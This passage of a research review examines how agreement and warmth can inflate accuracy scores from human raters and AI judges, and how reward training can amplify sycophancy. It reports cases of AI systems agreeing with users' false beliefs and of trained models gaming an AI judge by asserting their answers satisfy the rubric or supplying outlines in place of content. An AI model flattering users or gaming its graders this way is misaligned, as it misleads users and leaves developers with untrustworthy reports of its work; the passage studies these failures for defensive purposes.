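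| Authenticity | Sun and Wang: the effect of agreement depended on tone |
| Trust or reliability | Cheng and colleagues: higher for the supportive chatbot. Naveed and Fain: lower for the objective persona than the default. Carro: fell with the agreeing chatbot. Bo and colleagues: no difference |
| Quality, helpfulness or usefulness | Cheng and colleagues: 9 per cent higher for the supportive chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann: lower with extra sycophancy. Bo and colleagues: no difference |
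| Satisfaction or enjoyment | Naveed and Fain: lower for the objective persona. Conlon and Schwardmann: lower with extra sycophancy. Bo and colleagues: no difference |

The first two rows bear most directly on criterion bleed but contain the least evidence. Naveed and Fain asked users whether the model had "considered multiple perspectives fairly", which could have added evidence to the second row, but they report results only for respect, satisfaction and trust.

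### Crossing agreement with correctness

None of these studies varies agreement and correctness separately and then asks users to score accuracy. That would require answers that agree with a user who is right, agree with one who is wrong, correct one who is wrong, and wrongly contradict one who is right. None of the experiments with factual tasks includes the last kind, so researchers can compare agreement with disagreement only among correct answers, and cannot tell whether agreement also raises the scores of wrong answers.

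In the missing exchange, our user with the cold would say that antibiotics won't help, and the chatbot would tell her that they will. If she rated that answer 2 for accuracy, but rated the same false claim 4 when it matched what she had said, agreement would seem to have added two points.

A user might have a good reason to rate the agreeing answer as more accurate if she was already fairly sure of her belief and couldn't check it. The experimenter could avoid this problem by randomly assigning the position each user puts to the chatbot. If a coin toss decides that a user will argue that antibiotics kill viruses, she learns nothing about viruses when the chatbot agrees with her. If she still rated the agreeing answer as more accurate than a disagreeing one in the same tone, neither her prior belief nor the chatbot's manner could easily explain the difference.

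The weakness of this design is that people may care less about agreement with a position they didn't choose. A second group could state how sure they are of their real beliefs and then argue for them before seeing any answer. If agreement raised accuracy scores only in that group, users might have reasoned from their beliefs or enjoyed seeing them confirmed. It would be hard to tell which unless some of them could look up the facts before scoring.

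## AI judges as raters

AI judges' marks for different criteria are linked too, though most of the evidence comes from essays and summaries, and very little from agreeable answers. An AI judge has no dispute of its own in which an assistant could take its side, and it can score one criterion without access to its mark for another. Developers who use AI judges often rely on that separation. A rubric is a list of criteria with instructions for applying them, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines its criteria as "mutually independent units".

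### Twelve judges and 977 essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 audit, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli had twelve AI judges from four companies mark 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school examination. Each judge marked every essay three times, giving five marks each time, one for each competency in the official guide. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

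Sunkavalli measured halo with a version of the correlated-errors test described earlier. This version replaces the deserved mark with one that a statistical model predicts from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency. A residual is the gap between the actual mark and the predicted one, and residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals for different competencies.

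Residual halo averaged .264 across the twelve judges, ranging from .15 for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to .49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. A developer who only compared the judges' scores with people's would have missed this difference, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Amazon's Nova Pro both correlated at .51 with the human totals, yet their residual halo was .15 and .38. Residual halo also changed between versions, falling from .38 to .16 between Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 and rising from .25 to .49 between Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite, so a correction that suits one version of a judge may be badly wrong for the next.

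Residual halo, like other comparisons between raters, mostly misses a halo effect that all the judges share. It can also appear when there is no halo effect, because the model allows each essay only one overall level of quality. An essay that really is strong on two related competencies will therefore produce residuals that rise together.

### Why the comparison with people reversed

As planned, Sunkavalli compared the judges with trained human markers, who had scored two sets of English essays on several traits. The judges' average residual halo exceeded the pooled human figure of .148 by slightly more than the planned threshold of .10. But the judges marked Portuguese essays on five competencies, while the people marked English essays on other traits, so the difference might have come from the essays or the scoring scheme.

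Eleven of the judges then marked the same English essays on the same traits, and Sunkavalli analysed their marks and the people's in one model for each set:

| | AI judges, median | AI judges, range | The two human markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Set 7** | .19 | .07 to .36 | .36 and .47 |
| **Set 8** | .37 | .27 to .58 | .53 and .59 |

Once the eleven AI judges were added to the model, the human markers showed more halo than most of the judges, although the humans' marks hadn't changed. This is probably because the model's estimates of essay quality had changed. When the model included only two human markers, a marker's general liking for an essay largely became part of its estimated quality. After the AI judges were added, the estimate mostly reflected their marks. A person who liked an essay more than the judges did would then give it several marks above the model's predictions, which looks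 like halo.

If that is right, the joint model probably makes the AI judges look better than they are, because they outnumber the people. Sunkavalli also decided on this check after seeing the first result, and treats the question as unresolved. The audit provides no good evidence that AI judges show more halo than trained people, or that they show none.

### Damaging one quality at a time

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) damaged texts in known ways to see which quality of a text affected which mark, something residuals cannot show. They had GPT-4 alter summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data in 18 ways, from misspelling words to contradicting the source. They then compared AI judges' scores on eleven criteria before and after the changes. Forty annotators helped to check which criteria each kind of damage ought to affect.

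These are some of the average falls in GPT-3.5's scores, in points. Faithfulness and non-contradiction concern whether a text matches its source, so they are the closest to accuracy:

| Change to the text | Grammar | Fluency | Faithfulness | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 3.27 | 0.69 | 1.22 |
| Conflicting facts | 2.78 | 2.80 | 3.49 | 3.68 |
| Passive voice | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
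| Uncommon phrases | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Misspelling a word lowered a text's score for non-contradiction by 1.22 points, even though a spelling error doesn't contradict anything. The reverse effect was much larger, with conflicting facts lowering the grammar score by three quarters as much as they lowered the score for non-contradiction.

For agreeable answers, what matters is how much manner affects accuracy scores, and here that effect was weaker than the reverse. Style changes that introduced no mistakes, such as using the passive voice, hardly affected the two accuracy scores. Warmth seems more like a change of style than a spelling mistake, so this is mild evidence that a friendly tone alone would have had little effect on this judge's accuracy scores, at least when it had the source to check against.

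In Hu and colleagues' study, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did not clear up the judges' confusion between criteria. GPT-4 was better at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at leaving the others unchanged. Telling the judges to rely only on the criterion they were scoring brought slight, unstable improvements. Fuller definitions, listing the problems before scoring, and having the judge check its own evaluation did not help consistently either. With no criterion at all, the judges still reacted strongly to bad grammar and contradictions. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models have a default way of evaluating text that instructions do little to change.

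More recent judges can instead react too little. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes tests of seven judges with small edits, only some of which should have changed the verdict. Judges that scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant edits scored only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones. They detected edits that made a claim cover more cases, but largely missed edits that made it more certain.

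That weakness could raise an agreeing answer's accuracy score without any halo effect. "The tablets may help" and "the tablets will clear that virus" differ mainly in certainty, and the user with the cold would probably prefer the second. A judge that misses the difference will overrate the more certain version, even in an unfriendly answer.

### Several marks in one reply

A language model writes each part of its reply based on what it has already written, so when a judge gives several marks in one reply, the early marks can influence the later ones. Stureborg and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, using GPT models that gave each summary four marks at once. Summaries with a high mark on one quality got much higher marks on the next than the real relation between the qualities could justify. Moving coherence to a different place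 in the list also affected how the judge scored it.

Asking for accuracy first would prevent this kind of carry-over into the accuracy mark, though not a leak from the answer itself.

In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the resulting similarity between marks "criteria entanglement". They had an AI model rewrite texts to exploit it, and counted how often a judge's score then rose by more than a set amount. In creative writing, scores rose by that much for 28 per cent of rewritten texts, averaged across the five judges, compared with 11 per cent of texts without the rewriting. In role-playing dialogues, where the judges scored each criterion independently, the figures were 18 and 12 per cent.

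Li and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in the dialogues to independent scoring. That is plausible, but the dialogues also used a different scale, on which judges deducted points for specific faults, and a different threshold for counting a rise. A rise in the overall score is only indirect evidence that the separate marks converged, since some rewritten texts may have been better.

Their study also found a drawback to judging each criterion separately. When judges looked for faults on all the criteria together, they reported no more than about 15, even in dialogues that contained 20. Judging one criterion at a time removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults even where there were none. An AI judge asked only about accuracy might similarly report errors in a fully accurate answer.

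According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Feuer and colleagues (2025) computed Cronbach's alpha for each criterion and compared four judges. This statistic from psychological testing measures how consistent a judge's marks are across questions. An inaccurate judge can still have a high alpha, because correlated errors can raise it too. For example, a judge that marked one warm assistant too high on every question could look more reliable as a result.

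Another measure is the share of variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its separate marks explain. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work with figures ranging from 10 per cent for a DeepSeek model to 74 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. At 10 per cent, the verdicts depend mostly on noise or on things the rubric doesn't name. But a high figure doesn't rule out halo, because a judge that based every separate mark on its overall verdict would score close to 100 per cent.

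### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric?

Sunkavalli's audit tested separation most directly on six of the cheaper judges and 125 essays, in a test that was not part of the original plan. Scoring each competency in a separate call cut the median residual halo from .31 to .16, and the halo fell for five of the six judges. A separate call contains no earlier marks to carry over, so the remaining .16 must come from the judge's reading of the essay or from real links between the competencies that the statistical model did not remove.

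A larger comparison found little sign that reducing the halo effect improves marks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch tested three judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on nine sets of material that people had already marked, including chemistry answers, health advice, learners' essays and answers from HelpSteer2. Each judge scored 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion twice. It scored one criterion at a time on 19 September 2026, and all the criteria for a text together on 27 September.

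Many verdicts changed between the two runs. Some would have changed anyway, because these judges don't always repeat themselves, so Rao and Callison-Burch also reran the whole-rubric version on about a tenth of the texts:

| Judge | Verdicts that differed between the two methods | Verdicts that differed on a rerun | Accuracy with the whole rubric, relative to one criterion at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
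| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | +1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | +1.4 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | +0.3 points |

For all three judges, the method therefore changed verdicts significantly more often than a rerun did. But judging one criterion at a time did not bring the verdicts closer to the human marks. Luna and Gemini were slightly more accurate with the whole rubric, but only because both gained about six points on the learners' essays. Without those essays, none of the three judges was reliably more accurate with either method.

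Giving Luna the whole rubric may have pulled its marks for different essay traits closer together. When it scored traits one at a time, it matched people's marks for cohesion 44.6 per cent of the time and for syntax 13.2 per cent. With the whole rubric, cohesion fell to 32.6 per cent and syntax rose to 30.6 per cent. Marks that moved closer together would produce this pattern, because agreement with people would rise for the traits Luna had marked too harshly and fall for the one it had marked well. This is a guess, since the published comparisons do not include correlations between the traits.

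At least two explanations could reconcile these results with the audit. Scoring one criterion at a time may remove useful evidence along with an error, as for the manager who rated diligence better by taking skill into account. Or the people's marks may contain halo themselves, in which case a judge with the same halo will match them better. The correctness marks in HelpSteer2 correlate at 0.94 with the helpfulness marks, so they are a poor standard for deciding whether a judge has scored the two separately. A rule that gave every answer the same marks matched the HelpSteer2 marks 60 per cent of the time, more often than any of the three judges did with either method.

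Using several AI judges doesn't solve the problem either. The median of several judges' marks was never reliably better than the best single judge's marks. On every dataset with graded marks, the three judges and a simpler classifier-like model called Jev agreed more with one another than with the human raters. On HelpSteer2, for example, agreement was 0.66 among the models and 0.31 between the models and the human raters. A second AI judge is therefore a poor choice for the independent method that Campbell and Fiske's test requires.

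### Warm and agreeing answers

None of these experiments varied an answer's warmth or its agreement with a user. Some recent studies have AI judges assess warm or agreeing answers, but they don't isolate how warmth or agreement affects the accuracy score.

One example in *JudgeProfile* (2026) looks like a halo effect from warmth. Twenty-one AI judges and seven people compared two answers, and nearly all of them found the same one warmer. Fifteen of the 21 judges preferred the warmer answer overall, while the people favoured the other by four to three. Twenty judges also thought the warmer answer was better justified, and it led on 72 of 87 attributes. But it was also longer and more detailed, which may explain many of those votes. The example covers only one pair of answers, and neither the judges nor the people scored them for accuracy.

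*Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) describes a judge that compares 480 statistical analyses with a correct interpretation and flags changes of fact and changes of tone. This comes close to measuring accuracy and manner separately, but the tone flag applies only when the conclusion is essentially right. The two flags therefore largely exclude each other by definition, and the correlation between them can't show whether a cheerful tone led the judge to miss factual errors. To find out, someone would have to recheck the cheerful analyses for factual errors that the judge had treated as changes of tone.

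The judge in *FIGS* (2026) uses separate prompts to score sycophancy and acknowledgement of the user's feelings. The instructions for scoring acknowledgement include asking whether a reply would still address the user if the warm words were removed. On test conversations held back until the end, the judge's agreement with human labels was 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for acknowledgement, where 1 is perfect. A judge could reach these respectable figures even if most of its mistakes about sycophancy involved warm replies.

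Giving an AI judge the correct answer helps, but it leaves some room for leniency. In the preprint of Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth-training study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o had the correct answers when it graded. On a sample of 235, it agreed with one researcher 90.2 per cent of the time and with another 86.0 per cent, while the two researchers agreed with each other 95.7 per cent of the time. These overall rates can't show whether the judge's extra disagreements favoured warm answers, as they would if warmth raised accuracy scores.

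A developer might use an AI judge to measure agreement and subtract its effect from the accuracy marks, but the size of the correction would depend on the judge. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three judges assessed the same 28,402 answers, and the share they flagged for inappropriate agreement ranged from 30.6 to 42.1 per cent. In every dataset, however, all three found the preferred answers more agreeable than the rejected ones.

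The results for essays and summaries are a better guide to the effect of warmth than to the effect of agreement. Warmth is part of the text, like spelling or sentence structure, and those tests show roughly how far such features can affect marks for other qualities. Agreement depends on what the user said, and an essay isn't a reply to a user. An AI judge that reads "antibiotics will kill the virus" in the user's message might treat the claim as evidence, or defer to it as a sycophantic assistant would. Gaebler and colleagues found a positive weight on sycophancy, which suggests that an AI judge can favour agreement overall, though not that it scores agreeing answers as more accurate.

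The experiment described earlier, in which the answer stays the same and the user's message changes, would be much easier to run on an AI judge than on people. The judge could score the two versions in separate calls with no memory of the first, so seeing one could not affect the mark for the other. If the difference between paired marks had a standard deviation of one point, 784 answers would be enough to detect an average leak of 0.1 points 80% of the time. At the average price per call in Sunkavalli's audit, the 1,568 calls would cost about $7.

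## Training on separate scores

When developers train an assistant on a weighted total of several scores, any increase in the accuracy score due to an answer's agreeableness also raises the total.

### What a leak adds to the reward

In the earlier reward formula, the effective weight on agreeableness is its own weight plus the leak, λ, times the weight on accuracy. True accuracy and agreeableness are each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If accuracy has a weight of 0.7, agreeableness has no weight of its own and λ is 0.5, the effective weight on agreeableness is still 0.35. An answer that is one standard deviation more agreeable than another will then score higher unless the other is at least half a standard deviation more accurate. When agreeableness has no weight of its own, this threshold equals λ whatever the weight on accuracy.

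Adding criteria doesn't reduce the leak either. Suppose a developer splits the reward into accuracy (weighted 0.5), candour (0.3) and helpfulness (0.2), and agreement leaks into each mark at 0.5. The weighted leaks add up to 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.5, the same as for a single overall mark with a leak of 0.5. Splitting the score helps only if some of the separate marks leak less than the overall mark would, or if the developer measures agreeableness and subtracts it.

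In the first example, a weight of −0.35 on agreeableness would cancel the bonus, provided that the agreeableness mark measures agreement and nothing else. With less perfect marks, the same penalty has other effects:

| What the agreeableness mark picks up | Weight left on agreement | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| All agreement and nothing else | 0 | None |
| Only 60% of agreement, because it misses tactful forms | +0.14 | None |
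| Agreement, plus 0.4 times the answer's warmth | 0 | A weight of −0.14 on warmth |
| Agreement, plus random noise | 0 on average | Noise decides some close choices |

Noise in the agreeableness mark also lowers the estimate of λ that the developer uses to set the penalty. Suppose only 70 per cent of the variation in the mark reflects real agreeableness. Even with perfect ground truth for accuracy, and no true correlation between accuracy and agreeableness, a regression will give a λ of about 0.35 instead of 0.5. The developer then sets the penalty at 0.245, which leaves a bonus of 0.105 for agreeableness.

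### When optimisation amplifies agreement

A leak doesn't necessarily make an assistant more sycophantic. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on people's preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) makes agreement with false beliefs more common. Their model of this training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The exponent combines the answer's reward, r, with how strongly the developer optimises for reward, β.

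Training makes agreement more common exactly when agreement has a positive covariance with e^(βr) among the answers the assistant would have given before training. If optimisation is light, agreement spreads when agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than correcting ones.

Suppose an assistant endorses a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time, and every endorsement scores 1 point higher than every correction. Training with β = 1 raises the rate to 40 per cent, and β = 2 raises it to 65 per cent. An assistant that starts at 0.1 per cent reaches only 0.7 per cent with β = 2, because the training reweights answers that the assistant already gives.

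Training favors an agreeing answer only if the leak adds more to the total reward than the answer loses for being wrong. In the earlier example with a leak of 1.5 points, training would make the flat falsehood about antibiotics less common, because it still scored below the correction, but would make the tactful, partly wrong answer more common.

When optimisation is strong, comparing average scores can be misleading about which answers training will favour. Suppose every correction scores 1 point, while 95 per cent of agreeing answers score 0 and the most charming 5 per cent score 5. Agreeing answers average only 0.25 points, so light training makes them rarer. At β = 1, however, e^(βr) averages 8.4 for agreeing answers and 2.7 for corrections, so training favours agreement.

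Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average reward to the raters. They average the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one across a set of comparisons. If the usual preference formula fits the raters' choices, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when this figure is positive. A majority of votes for agreement doesn't guarantee that. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in each of nine comparisons and 1 per cent of the time in a tenth, they choose it 54 per cent of the time overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative.

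They also conjecture that the bias will be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because a rater who holds the misconception tends to favour the answer that matches it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, training on users' ratings is riskier than training on independent annotators' ratings.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a wrong belief from the user. A language model then wrote 64 answers to each question endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it. The endorsing answers received higher rewards on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. This figure doesn't measure criterion bleed, because the rewards were holistic and the two sets of answers may also have differed in length or confidence. But it does show that the condition for amplification holds fairly often. When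 the researchers repeatedly drew several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, drawing more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where endorsing answers had the higher average reward and reduced it on the others.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to return agreement to its rate before training, so in the example above it would be 1 point and the rate would go back to 20 per cent. Where answers that correct the belief already score high enough to prevent an increase in agreement, the penalty is zero. They prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one leaves the assistant closest to what ordinary training would have produced. A simpler version applies the same penalty to all prompts with a false belief and prevents an increase on average.

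The proof assumes that the developer can tell which users are mistaken and which answers agree with them. Agreement is hard to detect when an answer agrees by selective framing, and an assistant trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its errors. The correction also leaves the original 20 per cent in place. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the correction, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy.

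### Asking again without the user's opinion

Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from explicit rules or from models might avoid the annotators' bias. Gaebler and colleagues' results for models are mixed. The weight on sycophancy that they estimated from each model's rankings was positive for Gemma, as noted earlier, near zero for Qwen3 14B, and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

A weight near zero on agreement doesn't prove that a model's rankings were neutral about agreement. Suppose a model ranks answers by giving accuracy a weight of 0.7 and agreement a weight of 0.35, and its accuracy marks have a leak of 0.5. The leak accounts for the model's entire preference for agreement (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35), so the fitted weight on agreement is zero. A developer could read every weight in the reward and still miss the incentive to agree. Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version in which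 undesirable behaviours could not have positive weights, with similar results, but that rule wouldn't catch this leak.

Their measure of sycophancy is better protected against halo effects. An early version looked for signs such as praise, which may be justified. In the later version, an AI grader rewrites the conversation without the user's opinion, keeps everything relevant to the task, and gets a fresh answer from the model that gave the original one. The grader then compares the substance of the two answers. It reports whether the original moved towards what the user wanted to hear, away from it, or neither, and rates how far on a scale from 0 to 4. It is told to ignore differences in wording, tone, warmth and length.

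The penalty applies whether the score moves up or down. An assistant that marked down every poem its author liked, which Gaebler and colleagues call "performative independence", would be responding to the author's opinion just as much as one that marked those poems up.

In the training experiment, a user asked for feedback on a text and said that they liked or disliked it. The assistant had to include a rating from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured the gap between its ratings when the user liked the text and when the user disliked it. For each text, they prepared one answer for every possible rating, then trained the assistant on the answer with the highest reward. Raising the penalty on sycophancy substantially narrowed the gap for all three models. Training used only feedback on poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also narrowed for arguments. With strong penalties, the gap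 was smaller than in any of the other models they tested.

A narrower gap means that the ratings are more consistent, not necessarily more accurate. An assistant that gave every text a 3 would have no gap. Likewise, an assistant that recommended leftover antibiotics whether or not the user had mentioned her theory would score zero for sycophancy, because her theory didn't cause the mistake. The counterfactual check is therefore good at distinguishing deference from ignorance, but the developer still needs a reliable accuracy score.

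Some of the gap remained even with the strongest penalty. Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to imprecise grading, which can give the more sycophantic answer a lower sycophancy score. A larger penalty can't correct such errors. Suppose an honest answer deserves a score of 0 and a sycophantic one deserves 1, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A developer who always picks the answer with the lower score will pick the sycophantic one about 24 per cent of the time. Averaging four gradings of each answer cuts this to about 8 per cent if the errors are independent across gradings. The researchers recommend averaging but didn't do it here.

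### Five reward terms and what they measure

Mohsin and colleagues base their reward on a natural language inference (NLI) model rather than a rater's impression. An NLI model is a small model that takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The main baseline for comparison is the answer a model gave to the same question and evidence before any pressure. Compliments in the new answer should have little effect on the reward, because they neither follow from the baseline nor contradict it.

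The training data consist of 800 groups of questions with evidence on both sides. In one group, the user always claims that universal basic income would reduce poverty, speaking as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. The supplied evidence supports the user half the time and goes against the user the other half, so the assistant has to follow the evidence instead of always agreeing or always disagreeing.

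| Term | How the program computes it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 − probability that the baseline contradicts the answer | Everywhere |
| Context fidelity | Probability that the baseline implies the answer | Everywhere |
| Position consistency | Probability of implying − probability of contradicting | Where the evidence opposes the user |
| Agreement penalty | 1 point for hedging phrases + probability that the user's opinion implies the answer | Everywhere, subtracted |
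| Factual correctness | Probability that the baseline implies the answer | Mathematics and physics |

The five terms contain only three distinct measurements: how strongly the baseline implies the answer, how strongly it contradicts the answer, and the agreement penalty. Mohsin and colleagues say that each term governs an independent aspect of behaviour, but context fidelity and factual correctness are the same number, so on a physics question their weights add together. Position consistency also adds no new measurement, because it equals context fidelity plus pressure resistance minus 1.

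Another problem is that the term called factual correctness, as written, measures faithfulness to the supplied evidence rather than truth. Each group has two baselines, one for each side's evidence, and the researchers kept only groups whose baselines contradict each other. On a question with one right answer, at least one baseline must be wrong, but the formula still rewards matching it when its evidence is supplied.

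Mohsin and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 with one term removed at a time, and each removal mainly damaged one measure. Without pressure resistance, the difference between answers under low and high pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15. Without the agreement penalty, the agreement score rose from 0 to 0.29. Without position consistency, the contrast between answers to opposing evidence fell from 0.42 to 0.24.

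These results show that the weights matter, but not that the terms are independent. The test measures use the same NLI model as the reward, and some are nearly copies of the terms, so removing a term should worsen its own measure. Removing position consistency lowers the weight on the other two comparisons in exactly the cases where the evidence opposes the user, which are the hardest. The position consistency term is therefore useful for adjusting emphasis, but it adds no information.

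The terms for context fidelity and factual correctness are identical. Removing context fidelity cut the evidence score from 0.18 to 0.09, while removing factual correctness cut it only to 0.15. Mohsin and colleagues take this difference as evidence that the terms play distinct roles. But two identical measurements could easily produce it, because context fidelity applies to every question, factual correctness applies to only half the subjects, and their weights may differ.

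The evidence score is hard to interpret. In the main text, a higher score means the assistant follows its evidence, but in an appendix it means the assistant ignores it. The researchers also report identical results, to four decimal places, for the trained Llama 3.1 on factual and opinion questions. The match is probably a mistake, and all the comparisons above use these figures as their baseline.

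Results on a separate test, SycophancyEval, are more persuasive because the test uses forms of pressure absent from the training. When a user suggested a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models tested, but even the best trained model still gave in 53 per cent of the time. On the researchers' own measure, averaged over seven models, the share of answers that kept the same position under pressure rose from 96.1 to 97.2 per cent for factual questions and from 94.2 to 96.6 per cent for opinions. Training did not improve results on opinion questions in which the user was emotionally invested, and such investment may be the form of pressure closest to an ordinary wish for support.

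### Credit for claiming to be correct

An AI judge can also give an answer credit for including praise of itself. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) at New York University and Meta found this in *OPD Before RL* while training small models on science questions. An AI judge read each answer once and decided whether it met each criterion on a list. The reward was the weighted total of the criteria met.

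One task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. One answer received full marks without giving the derivation. It said that the argument was factual, the sections were clearly labelled and the rubric was satisfied. A different answer, which contained formulas, received 0.648 out of 1.

Such claims became more common as training went on. By step 600, a search for key phrases flagged 75.2 per cent of the answers from a model that had first learned by copying a teacher's complete answers. The teacher had seen the criteria and had been told to maximise its score, so the model may have picked up the habit from those answers. The search flagged only 1.7 per cent of the answers from a model that had first learned from the teacher's word-by-word probabilities for the model's own answers.

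Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers with the same criteria and weights. This time they told the judge to give no credit for claims of correctness alone and to quote the text that supplied the required content. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's fell from 0.894 to 0.889. Counting only the flagged answers, the first model lost about 0.57 points per answer.

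Almost all of the fall came from the judge's second reading, which lowered the average to 0.422. Checking the quotations lowered it by only another 0.018. The judge was given the new instructions and told to supply quotations at the same time, so it is unclear which made the difference. In the earlier tests with damaged texts, telling AI judges to stick to one criterion barely helped. A specific warning about a known trick, with evidence required for each mark, may work better than general advice.

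The second model's nearly unchanged score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge regraded few of its answers. Stricter grading might have lowered the scores of unflagged answers too. The phrase search can also miss other tricks. In another training run, the first method produced outlines with instructions to "discuss" or "provide" the required content, and regrading them lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

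The judge's mistake resembles criterion bleed, although none of this involved agreement with a user. A feature of the answer's manner raised its score for content, and training made that feature more common. The quotation rule wouldn't stop a judge from rewarding a false statement that agrees with the user. In the answer about the cold, a judge could accurately quote "the tablets will clear that virus", but would need to know the statement was false to mark it down.

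### Separate scores or better measurement?

The regrading result came from changing how the judge decided whether an answer met the criteria, not from splitting the score. Wang and colleagues used separate criteria with the same weights before and after the change. Under the original criteria, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2 per cent of the questions, so the scores on those questions didn't separate good answers from bad ones. The researchers didn't retrain the model with the stricter judge, so we don't know whether retraining would have improved the model or led it to another way of getting undeserved marks.

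An experiment on gender bias by Gaebler and colleagues comes closer to isolating the benefit of splitting the score. They altered a growing share of job-recommendation rankings to favour gender stereotypes, then fitted ordinary reward models and weighted rubrics to the rankings. Assistants trained with the ordinary reward models became more stereotyped as the share grew, while those trained with the rubrics changed little. The rubric had a criterion for whether a recommendation depended on gender but not for which gender it favoured, so no weight on that criterion could reward stereotypes specifically.

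The comparison wasn't quite even, because the rubric weights were fitted to only half as many of the altered comparisons and also had to fit unaltered rankings on other subjects. More importantly for criterion bleed, the researchers put the bias into the rankings and left the criterion scores alone. Although a rubric can filter out a preference that its criteria can't express, it can't filter out a bias already present in the accuracy score, because the developer wants that score to have a large weight.

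The sycophancy experiments combine both kinds of improvement, separate scores and better evidence for scoring. In the work of Gaebler and colleagues, the separate score let the developer adjust its weight, and the counterfactual check made a penalty based on that score worthwhile. They didn't train a comparison model with the same penalty applied to the older criterion, which looked for praise. Mohsin and colleagues compared their trained models with the originals, but not with a model trained on the same data using one overall score. They also combined their five terms into a single total before training, so the gains could come mostly from the contrasting evidence or the unpressured baseline rather than from having five terms.

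Four training runs on the same prompts and candidate answers could separate these effects. One assistant would learn from a rater's overall marks and another from the same rater's marks on separate criteria. The other two would learn from the same two kinds of marks, given by a rater who saw only the claims extracted from each answer and a reliable reference. Researchers would then check all four assistants' answers to mistaken users against ground truth. If agreeing with the user raises every mark equally, the second assistant should agree with mistaken users as often as the first.
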